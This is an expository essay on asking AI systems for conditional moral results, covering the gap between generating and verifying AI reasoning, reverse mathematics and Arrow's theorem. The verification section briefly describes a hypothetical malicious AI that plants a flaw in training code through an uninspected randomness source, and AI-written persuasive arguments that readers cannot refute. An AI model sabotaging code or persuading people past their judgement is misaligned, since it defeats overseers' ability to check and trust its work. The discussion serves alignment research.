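# Reverse mathematics and argument mapping as models for conditional moral results

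## What is a conditional moral result, and why ask an AI system for one?

A *conditional moral result* is a statement of the form "if these premises hold, this moral conclusion follows". Whoever offers it does not assert the premises. Mathematicians have long worked with statements of this form. In reverse mathematics, a branch of logic that dates from the 1970s, they ask which axioms a theorem needs, and they answer partly with reversals, which are proofs of an axiom from the theorem. Philosophers, teachers and policy analysts use a less formal method called argument mapping, in which they diagram the claims that count for or against a conclusion so that readers can see which premises it rests on. An AI system that worked in a similar way would give people a moral conclusion together with its assumptions, and people would have to check only the assumptions.

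A short argument against hedonism can serve as an example. Hedonism, in the sense that matters here, is the theory that a life goes well for the person who lives it exactly to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give its users any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank and believed that everything was really happening. Philosophers often turn his thought experiment into an argument like this one:

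1. If hedonism is true, then a life in the machine is as good for the person who lives it as a life outside with the same amounts of pleasure and pain.
2. A life in the machine is not as good for the person who lives it as such a life outside.
3. Therefore, hedonism is false.

A reader can ask whether the conclusion follows, whether the premises are true, and whether the words mean what they seem to mean. People tend to treat these as one question, but each needs a different kind of check.

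Whether the conclusion follows depends only on logic. The argument involves only two claims, that hedonism is true and that the machine life is as good, so there are four possible combinations of true and false. Logicians count an "if" sentence as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, which gives the following table.

| Hedonism is true | Machine life is as good | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Conclusion |
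|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | true | false | false |
| yes | no | false | true | false |
| no | yes | true | false | true |
| no | no | true | true | true |

Both premises are true only in the last row, and the conclusion is true there as well. An argument is *valid* if its conclusion cannot be false when all its premises are true, so this argument is valid. Checking this required no knowledge of pleasure or machines, and a simple program could do it. The same program would reject the argument if someone swapped premise 2 with the conclusion and inferred that the machine life is worse because hedonism is false. The third row shows why this inference fails. If the correct theory counted the variety of a person's experiences as well as their pleasantness, hedonism would be false, but the machine life could still be as good as the life outside.

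The table does not show whether the premises are true. A *sound* argument is a valid argument whose premises are all true. Most hedonists will say that the argument above is valid but unsound, because they think premise 2 is false. They may suspect that people who recoil from the tank are imagining waking up and discovering the deception, although nobody in the example wakes up. Their opponents find it plain that a person whose friends and achievements are all illusions is missing something. Both sides are making a judgement of *premise acceptance*, which is a judgement about whether a premise is true or fit to rely on. Checking the argument's logic cannot settle that judgement.

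An argument's wording can cause problems even when its logic is valid. The philosopher Fred Feldman has described a form of hedonism on which pleasure counts for more when the person takes it in something real. If "hedonism" covers that theory, premise 1 is false, since a hedonist of Feldman's kind can rank the machine life lower. The phrase "good for the person who lives it" can also be misread. Many readers judge premise 2 by asking whether they would get into the tank. But someone could refuse for the sake of a sick parent, or from a sense of duty, and still think that life in the tank would be better for the person living it. A reader who accepts premise 2 for such a reason has accepted a different claim from the one it states.

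Someone can know a conditional while rejecting both its antecedent and its consequent. A convinced hedonist knows as well as Nozick did that if premises 1 and 2 hold, then hedonism is false. She rejects the conclusion and the premises taken together, but she can see from the table that the conditional is true in all four rows. She can also use it to work out what her own position commits her to. If she accepts the first row, she must say that the machine life is as good. If she accepts the second, she must explain how hedonism could be true and the machine life worse. She cannot deny both premises at once, because no row makes both of them false.

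Conditionals are easy to produce, however, because anyone can make an argument valid by adding the premise "if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion". The whole dispute is then about whether that premise is true. A conditional moral result helps a reader only if its premises are easier to judge than its conclusion, or if it reveals a conflict among things the reader already believes.

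### The verification gap

One reason to ask an AI system for such results is that, as AI systems get better at moral reasoning or produce more of it, people will meet conclusions they can't reliably assess. The *verification gap* is the difference between the moral reasoning an AI system can produce and what people can reliably judge to be right.

In many fields the corresponding gap does little harm, because checking is much easier than finding. Few people could find the two prime factors of 8,051 in their heads, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 83 times 97 is 8,051. A reader with some training can follow a proof they would never have discovered, and a user can run a program they could not have written. Jan Leike (2022), in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, held that evaluation is easier than generation across a wide range of tasks. Leike, who then led work on alignment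 at OpenAI, was defending a plan in which AI systems would do much of the research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and people would concentrate on judging the results.

Some of Leike's examples are formal, such as the large class of computational problems whose solutions are quick to check but apparently slow to find. Others are everyday, such as buyers comparing smartphones they could never build. For research, Leike estimated that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, and pointed out that separate reviewing committees still agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. That agreement is weaker than it looks, because if each committee accepts about a quarter of the papers, which is near the usual rate, two committees choosing at random would agree 62.5% of the time. At that acceptance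 rate, 77% agreement means that each committee would reject nearly half of the papers the other accepted.

Leike also listed exceptions. Signing one's own name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Shoppers cannot judge nutritional supplements without laboratory equipment, so the market fills up with poor ones. Work designed to deceive may also be much harder to assess than honest work. Leike's example is a malicious AI system that plants a flaw in training code by controlling a source of randomness that the reviewer does not think to inspect.

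In the discussion beneath the post, Wei Dai, a writer self-taught in AI and philosophy, objected that alignment research includes philosophical problems, so Leike's plan would require AI systems to do philosophy as well. Dai thought the systems might not become good enough at it in time, or might lead people to accept conclusions that were wrong or that they would not have reached by themselves. Leike granted much of this. He wrote that "in philosophy evaluation is often much harder" and that he was not sure evaluation was always easier than generation. He could easily imagine an AI system writing a charismatic manifesto that readers would find persuasive and very difficult to refute. A false technical claim would be harder to make convincing in this way.

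They disagreed about how much this mattered. Leike doubted that preventing the worst outcomes would require answers to many new philosophical problems. He also thought that some questions, such as which beings deserve moral concern for their own sake, could wait from the standpoint of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most. Dai answered that longtermism might itself be mistaken, in which case waiting could mean committing an atrocity. He added that persuasive arguments for the rights of AI systems would arrive soon, whether or not anyone was ready to judge them. Neither offered measurements. Leike was optimistic about evaluation, but he and Dai both thought the checker's advantage was most in doubt in philosophy.

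Dai (2024), in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, later asked whether philosophy might be a weak spot for AI in the way that hands were for image generators, which were then notorious for drawing them with four or six fingers. Developers get quick feedback on hands because bad ones are easy to recognise, and they can always photograph more. In philosophy, bad work is hard to recognise, nobody can quickly produce more good work, and nobody has a clear account of what makes it good. Dai has since noted that generated hands have become a lot better, as the comparison would lead one to expect, since everyone can see the fault.

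In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026) wrote that people discussing alignment often sense that it is partly a philosophical problem, and perhaps especially an ethical one. An earlier essay in the series, from 2025, described more generally which research is hard to check. Some research aims to raise a number, such as a model's score on a test, and anyone can see whether the number went up. Natural scientists run experiments and test predictions, and mathematicians check proofs. Carlsmith uses "conceptual research" to mean work that neither experiments nor formal methods do much to settle, so readers can only think about it and decide whether it is good. His examples are philosophy, futurism and political debate, and he considers the human record in them poor.

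Carlsmith classifies research by how it can be checked, regardless of how much conceptual thinking went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it is not conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense because astronomers could test it against the orbit of Mercury. Work can therefore change category when someone finds a new way to check it, and a conditional moral result is meant to bring about that change for one part of a moral argument.

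*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) describes the British philosopher Timothy Williamson's view that philosophy is a science much like any other, though not a natural science, just as mathematics and computer science are not. If he is right, methods that let people trust machine-made mathematics might carry over to ethics. But ethics is least like mathematics in its starting points, because most mathematicians work from axioms that their colleagues accept, whereas moral philosophers disagree about premises as much as about anything else.

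Bentham's Bulldog is also more hopeful than Dai in *Can AI do philosophy?*, which the pseudonymous blogger wrote as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. The piece argues that people can recognise better philosophy than they can write. For example, it is easier to see that Derek Parfit, one of the most admired moral philosophers of the last century, was doing excellent work than to match him. Philosophers could therefore grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, and each generation of systems could then grade a slightly better one. Bentham's Bulldog admits that this process might not lead to the truth, since an ideal Kantian, who puts duties first, and an ideal utilitarian, who puts total well-being first, might reason equally well and never agree. Graders can at least partly judge how well someone argues, but it is much harder for them to judge whether the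 starting points are right.

### Two ways to close the gap

The work on a conditional moral result can be divided. The AI system supplies a derivation and a complete list of the premises it uses. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, confirms that the conclusion follows from the listed premises alone. People then judge the premises. In the argument about the machine, the proof assistant would replace the table, and the reader would concentrate on premise 2 and the meaning of "hedonism".

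The program's check would catch any assumption that the derivation relied on but the AI system had left off the list, because the derivation would fail without it. It would miss other omissions. A critic of Carlsmith's essay observed that people can usually confirm an omission that an AI system points out, but can't confirm its report that nothing is missing. Similarly, a proof assistant can't detect that the premises ignore a fourth theory of well-being, or that an equally plausible set of premises leads to the opposite conclusion.

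Carlsmith makes a related point about formal work in conceptual research. He thinks the mathematics is seldom the main contribution, and that what matters is whether the formal system has captured something important. In ethics, the people who read the premises would still have to make that judgement, and philosophers can deny almost any premise without contradicting themselves. The proposal therefore depends on the empirical claim that people judge premises more reliably than they judge conclusions.

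Bentham's Bulldog describes a rival proposal that does not depend on that claim. He credits it to the researcher Carl Shulman and calls it arguably the most promising. Developers would train several superintelligent systems, each with a different "epistemic constitution", meaning a general policy for forming beliefs. The policies might differ in how heavily they rely on intuitions or simple theories, and in whether they trust intuitions about particular cases or about general principles. The developers would then test the systems on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting. The constitutions that did best would be used to answer the questions that nobody can check, either singly or as a pool whose shared answers would carry the most weight.

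Both ideas use a check that works in one area to justify trust in another, but they check different things. To judge whether a string theory textbook is reliable, a person can learn enough physics to read it, or can look at its authors' reputation and the reviews it went through. Carlsmith distinguishes these as evaluating an output and evaluating the process behind it. A conditional moral result lets a reader examine part of the output, while under Shulman's proposal the reader trusts the process and need not follow the reasoning.

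Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is perhaps a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions, and gives reasons why Shulman's method might fail. Success on checkable questions may come mostly from finding simple theories that fit the data, and moral questions may require something else. Answering them may depend on starting with the right intuitions, in which case a system could reason flawlessly from wrong ones and never discover the error. He replies that advanced systems would probably lack some common human failings, such as neglecting the size of a problem because large numbers are hard to picture. That would remove one source of bad intuitions, but neither that nor a record of success in physics or forecasting would show that the remaining intuitions are correct.

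Mistaken starting assumptions are a problem for the conditional approach too, but it leaves the user to judge them. Suppose one system begins from Kantian assumptions and another from utilitarian ones, and both reason perfectly. Under Shulman's proposal, a user would receive the verdict of whichever system had the better record on checkable questions, or a blend of the two verdicts. With conditional results, the user would receive two valid arguments, each with a list of its premises, and would have to choose between them.

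## How does reverse mathematics show which axioms a theorem needs?

The premises of a valid argument imply its conclusion, but the conclusion may also follow from weaker premises. People usually look for an argument that assumes less and give up when they fail to find one. Geometers spent some two thousand years trying to prove Euclid's parallel postulate from his other postulates, and the way mathematicians finally settled the question became the pattern for reverse mathematics.

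Euclid's fifth postulate, the parallel postulate, is in its modern form the claim that through any point not on a given line there is exactly one line that never meets the given line. Euclid's proof of the Pythagorean theorem depends on it. The postulate seemed less obvious than the others, and geometers from antiquity onwards tried to derive it from them. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians described geometries in which all the other postulates hold and this one fails. Such a geometry is a countermodel, and it shows that the parallel postulate does not follow from the others.

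This does not yet show that the Pythagorean theorem needs the postulate, because a proof other than Euclid's might avoid it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reverse Mathematics* (2024), one settles the question by deriving the parallel postulate from the Pythagorean theorem and the other postulates, which geometry students now do as an exercise. If anyone could prove the theorem from the other postulates alone, they could add this derivation and so prove the parallel postulate from the others, which is impossible. The theorem is therefore true in exactly those geometries where the postulate is true.

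The derivation from theorem to postulate is a *reversal*, and the other postulates are its *base theory*, the background for both directions of the proof. Mathematicians say that the theorem and the postulate are equivalent "over" that base theory. Any two statements that a base theory proves are equivalent over it, and so are any two that it refutes. Over ordinary arithmetic, for example, "there are infinitely many primes" and "7 is odd" each imply the other, but we learn nothing about primes from that. The equivalence in geometry is informative because the base theory neither proves nor refutes the parallel postulate. David Hilbert, who gave geometry a modern set of axioms in 1899, showed that his other axioms have models in which the parallel postulate is true and models in which it is false.

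Something similar happened in set theory. In 1904 Ernst Zermelo used the axiom of choice, which lets one pick a member from every set in any collection of non-empty sets at once, even without a rule for picking. Leading mathematicians objected, and Zermelo replied that some elementary theorems could not be proved without the axiom. Others later proved him right by deriving the axiom from those theorems. As Gronwald recounts in *A Practice-Based Critique of Reverse Mathematics* (2024), a master's thesis from Amsterdam, the Polish mathematician Wacław Sierpiński showed that important results by the axiom's critics, including Henri Lebesgue, could not be proved without it. Sierpiński thought mathematicians should work out exactly which proofs depend on the axiom, whether or not they believed it.

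### Friedman's question

The American logician Harvey Friedman made this kind of inquiry systematic. Friedman's 1975 paper, from a talk at the 1974 International Congress of Mathematicians, opens with the question "What are the proper axioms to use in carrying out proofs of particular theorems". Friedman counts axioms as proper to a theorem if one can prove the theorem from the axioms and the axioms from the theorem. Stephen Simpson, a logician at Pennsylvania State University, worked through hundreds of theorems with a series of doctoral students in the 1980s and 1990s, and logicians have since applied the method even to Kenneth Arrow's theorem on voting. Simpson (2006), in the standard textbook, *Subsystems of Second Order Arithmetic*, asks which axioms about the existence of sets ordinary mathematics needs, and takes "needed" to mean that the axioms should be as weak as possible.

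The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a base theory that is strong enough to express the theorem and do routine reasoning about it, but too weak to prove it.
2. Translate the theorem into the formal language of the base theory.
3. Add an axiom to the base theory and prove the theorem. Often this only means formalising the usual proof.
4. Take the axiom away again, add the theorem in its place, and prove the axiom.

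Logicians also have to show that the base theory is too weak to prove the theorem, usually by finding a model in which the base theory's axioms are true and the theorem is false.

### Second-order arithmetic and the Big Five

Friedman and Simpson worked in second-order arithmetic, a formal system for natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) and sets of natural numbers. Some of its axioms are familiar rules for adding, multiplying and ordering numbers. Another axiom, induction, is that a set contains every natural number if it contains 0 and contains n + 1 whenever it contains n. The rest are comprehension axioms, one for each condition that can be written in the system's language. Each guarantees that there is a set containing exactly the numbers that meet its condition.

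Logicians obtain weaker systems by restricting comprehension to some conditions. They can then measure what a theorem needs by how complicated the sets are that one must assume exist to prove it. A model of these systems can leave out some sets of numbers as long as the axioms hold, which allows logicians to construct countermodels.

Mathematicians also talk about fractions, curves and groups, so they have to code these objects as numbers or sets of numbers. One can code the pair (a, b) as the single number (a + b)² + a. The pair (3, 4) becomes 52, and since 49 is the largest square up to 52, one can recover a + b = 7 and a = 3. An integer is a pair that stands for a difference, so (0, 17) codes −17. A fraction is a pair of integers. A real number is an endless sequence of fractions in which the kth term lies within 2^(−k) of every later one. Such a sequence is a set of pairs, and therefore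 a set of numbers.

The usual base theory is RCA₀ ("recursive comprehension axiom"), where the zero marks a restriction on induction. RCA₀ guarantees that a set exists when a finite search would confirm that any member belongs to it and another would confirm that any nonmember does not. A program can run both searches side by side until one finishes, so these are the sets whose membership a program could decide, given any sets already available. The computable sets form a model of RCA₀. RCA₀ is enough for the ordinary arithmetic of real numbers and for some substantial theorems about continuous functions.

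Four stronger systems recur so often that logicians call them, together with RCA₀, the *Big Five*. Each is stronger than the one before it.

| System | What it adds to RCA₀ | A theorem equivalent to the addition over RCA₀ |
|---|---|---|
| WKL₀ | Weak König's lemma: every infinite tree of finite sequences of 0s and 1s has an infinite path | Heine–Borel theorem: if a sequence of open intervals covers the line from 0 to 1, finitely many of them cover it |
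| ACA₀ | Arithmetical comprehension: a set exists for every condition that refers to "all" or "some" numbers, but not to "all" or "some" sets | Monotone convergence theorem: every bounded increasing sequence of real numbers has a limit |
| ATR₀ | Arithmetical transfinite recursion: one can repeat an arithmetical construction along any countable well-ordering | Of any two countable well-orderings, one matches the other or an initial part of it |
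| Π¹₁-CA₀ | Π¹₁ comprehension: a set exists for every condition of the form "for every set X, …", where the rest is arithmetical | Any countable abelian group splits into two parts, one divisible and one reduced |

A well-ordering is an ordering with no infinite descending sequence, such as the usual order of the natural numbers, or the order that puts all the even numbers before all the odd ones. An abelian group is a collection with an operation that behaves like the addition of integers. It is divisible if one can divide every member by any positive whole number and stay inside the group, as with fractions. It is reduced if its only divisible part is zero, as with the integers.

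Friedman and Simpson chose these systems partly to fit the theorems they classify. Simpson writes that ACA₀ and Π¹₁-CA₀ were obvious systems to try, but that many theorems seemed to fall into the gaps, so WKL₀ and ATR₀ were added to fill them. Still, nothing guaranteed that so few systems would classify so many theorems. A great many theorems from analysis, algebra, logic and topology turn out to be either provable in RCA₀ or equivalent to one of the four.

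### A reversal worked in full

Arithmetical comprehension and the monotone convergence theorem seem to have different subjects. The axiom is about which sets of numbers exist, while the theorem, from introductory calculus, is about sequences such as 0.3, 0.33, 0.333 and so on, which rises towards one third.

To prove the theorem from the axiom, take an increasing sequence whose terms all lie between 0 and 2. (The same argument works for other bounds.) For each k, divide this range into steps of width 2^(−k), and let g(k) be the largest i for which some term is at least i · 2^(−k). This means that some term is at least i · 2^(−k) and no term is at least (i + 1) · 2^(−k). The condition quantifies only over positions in the sequence, which are numbers, so arithmetical comprehension provides a set that codes g. The fractions g(0), g(1)/2, g(2)/4 and so on then converge at the required rate to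 a real number, which is the limit of the sequence.

The reversal drops the axiom and assumes only RCA₀ and the monotone convergence theorem. Simpson shows that, over RCA₀, arithmetical comprehension is equivalent to the simpler principle that for every function f from numbers to numbers, the set of values f takes (its range) exists. The proof only needs to establish this for functions that never take the same value twice.

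Let f be such a function, and suppose someone wants to know whether m is one of its values. They can compute f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on, and if m is a value, it will eventually turn up. If it isn't, they will search forever, because however many values they check, m might still come next. They need to know when to stop, and they can work that out from the limit of a suitable sequence.

Define cₙ as the sum of 2^(−f(i)) for i from 0 to n. The sums increase with n. Since f never repeats a value, each of the terms 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … enters the sum at most once, so cₙ stays below their total, 2. Each cₙ is a fraction computable from f, so the sequence exists in RCA₀. By the monotone convergence theorem, it has a limit, c.

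If f takes the value m only after stage n, then m adds 2^(−m) to the sum after that stage, so c exceeds cₙ by at least 2^(−m). Therefore, once the gap between cₙ and c is smaller than 2^(−m), m cannot appear at any later stage. Since the sums approach c, there is always such a stage n, and checking f(0) to f(n) shows whether f ever takes the value m.

For example, let f(0) = 3, f(1) = 0 and f(2) = 5, and let the limit be 1.17. The first three sums are 0.125, 1.125 and 1.15625. Checking whether 4 is a value requires a gap below 2^(−4), or 0.0625. The gap after two values is 0.045, and 4 is not among those two, so it is not a value. Checking whether 5 is a value requires a gap below 0.03125. This takes three values, which leave a gap of about 0.014, and 5 is among them.

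Given c, a finite search can therefore settle whether m is a value of f. If it is, the search finds an i with f(i) = m. If it is not, the search finds an n at which the gap is below 2^(−m) and none of f(0) to f(n) equals m. Whenever the gap is that small, a finite computation can confirm it, because c is a sequence of fractions that converges at a known rate. Recursive comprehension requires this pair of searches, so, given c, RCA₀ proves that the range of f exists as a set.

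To finish, we take any condition of the form "there is a k that stands in a given relation to n", where a program can check the relation. We list the pairs (k, n) in which k is the smallest number that works for n, and let f(i) be the n in the ith pair. Each n has only one smallest k, so f never repeats a value, and its range is the set of numbers that meet the condition. (If the list is finite, RCA₀ already proves that the set exists.) For conditions with several layers of "all" and "some", we repeat the argument, removing one layer at a time and treating the resulting set as given. This yields the whole of arithmetical comprehension.

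RCA₀ does not prove the theorem by itself, so the equivalence is not trivial. In 1949 Ernst Specker constructed computable, bounded, increasing sequences whose limits no program can compute. Letting f list the programs that eventually halt gives such a sequence. A program that could compute its limit c could decide which programs halt, by the method just described, and Alan Turing had shown that no program can do this. In the model that contains only computable sets, the axioms of RCA₀ are all true, but Specker's sequence has no limit, so the monotone convergence theorem is false. Friedman's proof of the reversal uses Specker's construction.

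### Sufficient, irredundant and necessary premises

These arguments establish three different things about arithmetical comprehension. It is *sufficient*, because a proof derives the theorem from it and the base theory. It is *irredundant*, because the base theory alone does not prove the theorem, as the countermodel of computable sets shows. It is *necessary*, because a reversal derives it from the theorem and the base theory.

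A necessary axiom is irredundant if the other assumptions leave it open, because a proof of the theorem without the axiom could be combined with the reversal to prove the axiom from those assumptions. An irredundant axiom need not be necessary, and the standard example is Ramsey's theorem for pairs, which Frank Ramsey proved in a paper published in 1930. It states that if every pair of natural numbers is coloured either red or blue, there is an infinite set of numbers whose pairs all have the same colour. ACA₀ proves the theorem and RCA₀ does not, so arithmetical comprehension is sufficient and irredundant. But David Seetapun and Theodore Slaman proved in 1995 that the theorem does not imply arithmetical comprehension. Logicians have also shown that WKL₀ does not prove the theorem and that the theorem does not imply weak König's lemma. The theorem is therefore equivalent to none of the five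 systems, and Simpson calls the case anomalous. The corresponding theorem for triples is equivalent to arithmetical comprehension.

The argument about Nozick's experience machine shows the same difference. If one drops either premise, the conclusion that hedonism is false no longer follows, so the premises are irredundant. But the conclusion does not imply the second premise, that life in the machine is worse, since someone who also values variety of experience can reject that premise and still hold that hedonism is false. By contrast, arithmetical comprehension is necessary for the monotone convergence theorem, so anyone who accepts RCA₀ and rejects arithmetical comprehension must also reject the theorem.

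A reversal also shows that the axiom is exactly as strong as the theorem over the base theory, so the theorem has not been reduced to a weaker claim. The axiom can still be easier to judge, because it restates the theorem as a claim about which sets exist, and a person may have settled views about sets but none about limits. The same axiom is also equivalent to dozens of other theorems, which gives more evidence for judging it.

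An axiom that one theorem needs may be unnecessary for others. The Heine–Borel theorem needs weak König's lemma, yet adding the lemma to RCA₀ produces no new theorems about the natural numbers alone. Someone who doubts that the lemma is true of infinite trees can still use it as a shortcut in arithmetic, because anything they prove there can also be proved without it.

### The axioms of a proof and the axioms of a theorem

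Eastaugh (2018), in *Computational reverse mathematics and foundational analysis*, distinguishes two easily confused questions about a proof, namely which axioms it uses and whether the theorem needs them or could be proved from weaker ones.

A proof can use much stronger axioms than its theorem needs, as the intermediate value theorem shows. The theorem says that a continuous function which is negative at one end of an interval and positive at the other is zero somewhere in between. A common textbook proof takes the least upper bound of the points at which the function is negative. The principle that bounded sequences of real numbers have least upper bounds is equivalent to arithmetical comprehension, so a list of that proof's assumptions would include something at least that strong. But the theorem needs only RCA₀, where one can prove it by considering two cases. If the function is zero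 at some rational number, there is nothing more to prove. Otherwise, a program can compute the function's sign at every rational number, so one can repeatedly halve the interval, keeping the half in which the sign changes, and close in on a zero.

The axioms used in a proof, which the proof assistant Lean can list, are therefore sufficient assumptions. Mathematicians can shorten the list by finding a better proof, but comparing proofs cannot show that an assumption is necessary, which takes a countermodel or a reversal.

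Eastaugh also uses a dispute between two imaginary colleagues to show how a reversal can bear on a disagreement. Sarah, a predicativist, thinks a definition should never refer to a totality that includes the thing it defines. She therefore accepts arithmetical comprehension but rejects Π¹₁ comprehension, in which the defining condition ranges over all sets of numbers. Rebecca thinks the axioms Sarah accepts are too weak for mathematics. She picks a respectable theorem of algebra, that every countable abelian group splits into a divisible part and a reduced part, and Sarah is inclined to believe it. Rebecca then points out that over RCA₀, which Sarah accepts, the theorem implies Π¹₁ comprehension.

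Sarah now has to give up either the theorem or her predicativism, or explain why the appeal to ordinary mathematical practice should not persuade her. Eastaugh does not regard this as a decisive argument against her, since she may have known all along that her view would require her to give up some mathematics. The reversal shows her how much she would have to give up. Rebecca's proof can show her this only because they both accept the laws of classical logic, the base theory and the view that the formal sentence faithfully expresses the theorem about groups.

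Sarah also needs a reason to think that Π¹₁ comprehension lies outside what she accepts, and she cannot get one from her own axioms. Logicians usually show that ACA₀ does not prove Π¹₁ comprehension by constructing a model of ACA₀ in which it fails. This also proves that ACA₀ is consistent, which ACA₀ itself cannot prove, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. In Eastaugh's view, she may have to treat the judgement as a basic belief that she would give up if shown to be wrong, or else rely on her confidence that ACA₀ is correct.

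### How results depend on the base theory and the coding

Every result of this kind is relative to a base theory, which can be too strong or too weak. Full second-order arithmetic proves every theorem in the table, so using it as the base would make them all equivalent and hide their differences. A base theory that is too weak cannot support the coding of pairs and sequences. Friedman moved to a weaker base within a year or so of the first paper, after finding that the results still held with much less induction. Some reversals need a stronger base than RCA₀. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Cantor–Bendixson theorem, on the structure of closed sets, is equivalent to Π¹₁ comprehension over ACA₀. That equivalence gives no guidance to someone who doubts ACA₀.

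The base theory includes a logic as well as axioms. The proof of the intermediate value theorem in RCA₀ assumes that either the function is zero at some rational number or it is zero at none, even if nobody can tell which. Constructive mathematicians reject that step because they accept a claim that one of two alternatives holds only when they can say which one. The theorem as usually stated is not provable constructively, so its place at the bottom of the hierarchy depends on classical logic.

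Coding can also make it harder to tell which axioms a theorem needs. Mathematicians often define a real number as a class of sequences that converge to the same point. Second-order arithmetic has no variables for classes of sets, so logicians represent the number by a single sequence and define when two sequences count as equal. Gronwald argues that such encodings are to some extent arbitrary, and that in practice logicians can match the same theorem with different axioms.

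Small changes of wording can have the same effect. The full König's lemma is that every infinite tree in which each point has finitely many branches contains an infinite path. It is equivalent to arithmetical comprehension. The version for trees with a known bound on the number of branches at each point is equivalent to a weaker axiom, weak König's lemma.

Cousin's lemma, a result from the theory of integration, varies much more. By this lemma, if every point from 0 to 1 is assigned a positive width and surrounded by an open interval of that width, then finitely many of these intervals cover the whole line from 0 to 1. Barrett (2020) studied how the lemma's strength depends on the kind of function that assigns the widths. For continuous functions, the lemma is equivalent to weak König's lemma. For limits of sequences of continuous functions, it is at least as strong as arithmetical comprehension,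 and for limits of sequences of those functions, it is at least as strong as arithmetical transfinite recursion. Dag Normann and Sam Sanders studied the lemma in a richer language that has variables for functions on the real numbers, so they did not have to code these functions. In that language, the lemma implies the whole of second-order arithmetic, which is far stronger than any of the five systems.

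Logically, these are four different theorems with one name, each with a definite strength. But a mathematician who asks which axioms Cousin's lemma needs still gets four answers, ranging from an axiom that adds nothing to arithmetic to one of the strongest theories in the field. To choose between them, the mathematician has to decide which functions the lemma was meant to cover.

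## What did reverse mathematics find about Arrow's theorem on voting?

Kenneth Arrow's theorem is about ways of combining many people's preferences into a single ranking. Some of its hypotheses are moral, so it can show what reverse mathematics measures when a theorem has normative content. The Marquis de Condorcet described the underlying problem in 1785, using cases like this one, in which three voters rank three options.

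| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose that, of three voters, 1 and 3 prefer A to B, 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Majority voting on each pair then ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is a cycle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), writers before Arrow studied the properties of particular voting methods, while Arrow began with properties that a method might be required to have and asked which methods have them all.

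Here a *rule* takes one ranking from each voter and returns a ranking for society. Rankings may contain ties but not cycles. The now standard form of the theorem has six conditions.

1. Unrestricted domain: the rule returns a social ranking for every combination of rankings the voters could have. With three voters and three options there are 2,197 combinations, since each voter has 13 possible rankings.
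2. Unanimity: if every voter strictly prefers one option to another, so does society.
3. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how society ranks two options depends only on how each voter ranks those two.
4. No dictator: there is no voter whose strict preferences society always shares, whatever the others prefer.
5. There are finitely many voters.
6. There are at least three options.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all six.

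### Decisive coalitions

Eastaugh (2024), in *Arrow's Theorem, Ultrafilters, and Reverse Mathematics*, worked from a proof that Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann published in 1972. The proof uses Arrow's idea of a decisive coalition. A coalition is any set of voters, and it is *decisive* if society prefers one option to another whenever all its members do, whatever the other voters prefer. A dictator is a decisive coalition with one member.

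Kirman and Sondermann showed that if a rule meets unanimity and independence, and the domain is unrestricted and there are at least three options, then its decisive coalitions form an *ultrafilter*. This is a collection of coalitions with five properties:

- It contains the coalition of all voters.
- It does not contain the empty coalition.
- If it contains a coalition, it contains every larger coalition that includes that one.
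- If it contains two coalitions, it contains their overlap.
- For every coalition, it contains either that coalition or the coalition of everyone else.

With three voters, the coalitions {3}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3} form an ultrafilter. The majorities {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3} do not form one, because {1, 3} and {2, 3} overlap only in {3}, which is not a majority.

Condorcet's example shows why decisive coalitions must have the overlap property. Suppose {1, 3} and {2, 3} are both decisive. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so society has both preferences. Since a ranking has no cycles, society must also prefer C to B, even though voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C. By independence, society prefers C to B whenever voter 3 does and the others prefer B to C.

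This power extends to other pairs. Suppose voter 3 ranks the options C, B, A, and the others rank them B, A, C. Society prefers C to B, as before, and B to A, by unanimity. It must therefore prefer C to A, although only voter 3 does. Repeating the argument covers every pair, and a further step covers cases in which some of the others agree with voter 3 or are indifferent, so {3} is decisive. The same argument shows that the overlap of any two decisive coalitions is decisive, even with more than three voters.

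A similar argument gives the last property on the list. Take any coalition, and suppose its members rank the options B, C, A while everyone else ranks them A, B, C. By unanimity society prefers B to C, so it must prefer B to A or A to C. If it prefers B to A, the coalition has prevailed alone, and if it prefers A to C, everyone else has prevailed over the coalition.

Arrow's theorem follows in a few lines. Suppose no single voter is decisive. Then for each voter, the coalition of all the others is decisive. The overlap of two decisive coalitions is also decisive, so the coalition of everyone but voters 1 and 2 is decisive. If there are finitely many voters, we can keep removing them one at a time until we reach the empty coalition, which cannot be decisive. So some single voter is decisive, and is therefore a dictator.

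### Infinitely many voters

If there are infinitely many voters, removing them one at a time never reaches the empty coalition. Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that some rules then meet all the other conditions. Such a rule corresponds to a *non-principal* ultrafilter, one that contains no single-voter coalition. Given such an ultrafilter, society can rank one option at least as high as another whenever the coalition of voters who do so belongs to the ultrafilter.

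*The non-democratic side of regular sets* (Laguzzi 2020) describes two reasons economists study infinite populations, even though no electorate is infinite. Robert Aumann modelled a competitive market with a continuum of traders because each trader's influence on prices is supposed to be negligible. H. Reiju Mihara considered finitely many people who are uncertain which of infinitely many possible states is actual. If each person has preferences for each state, economists can treat every pairing of a person with a state as a separate voter.

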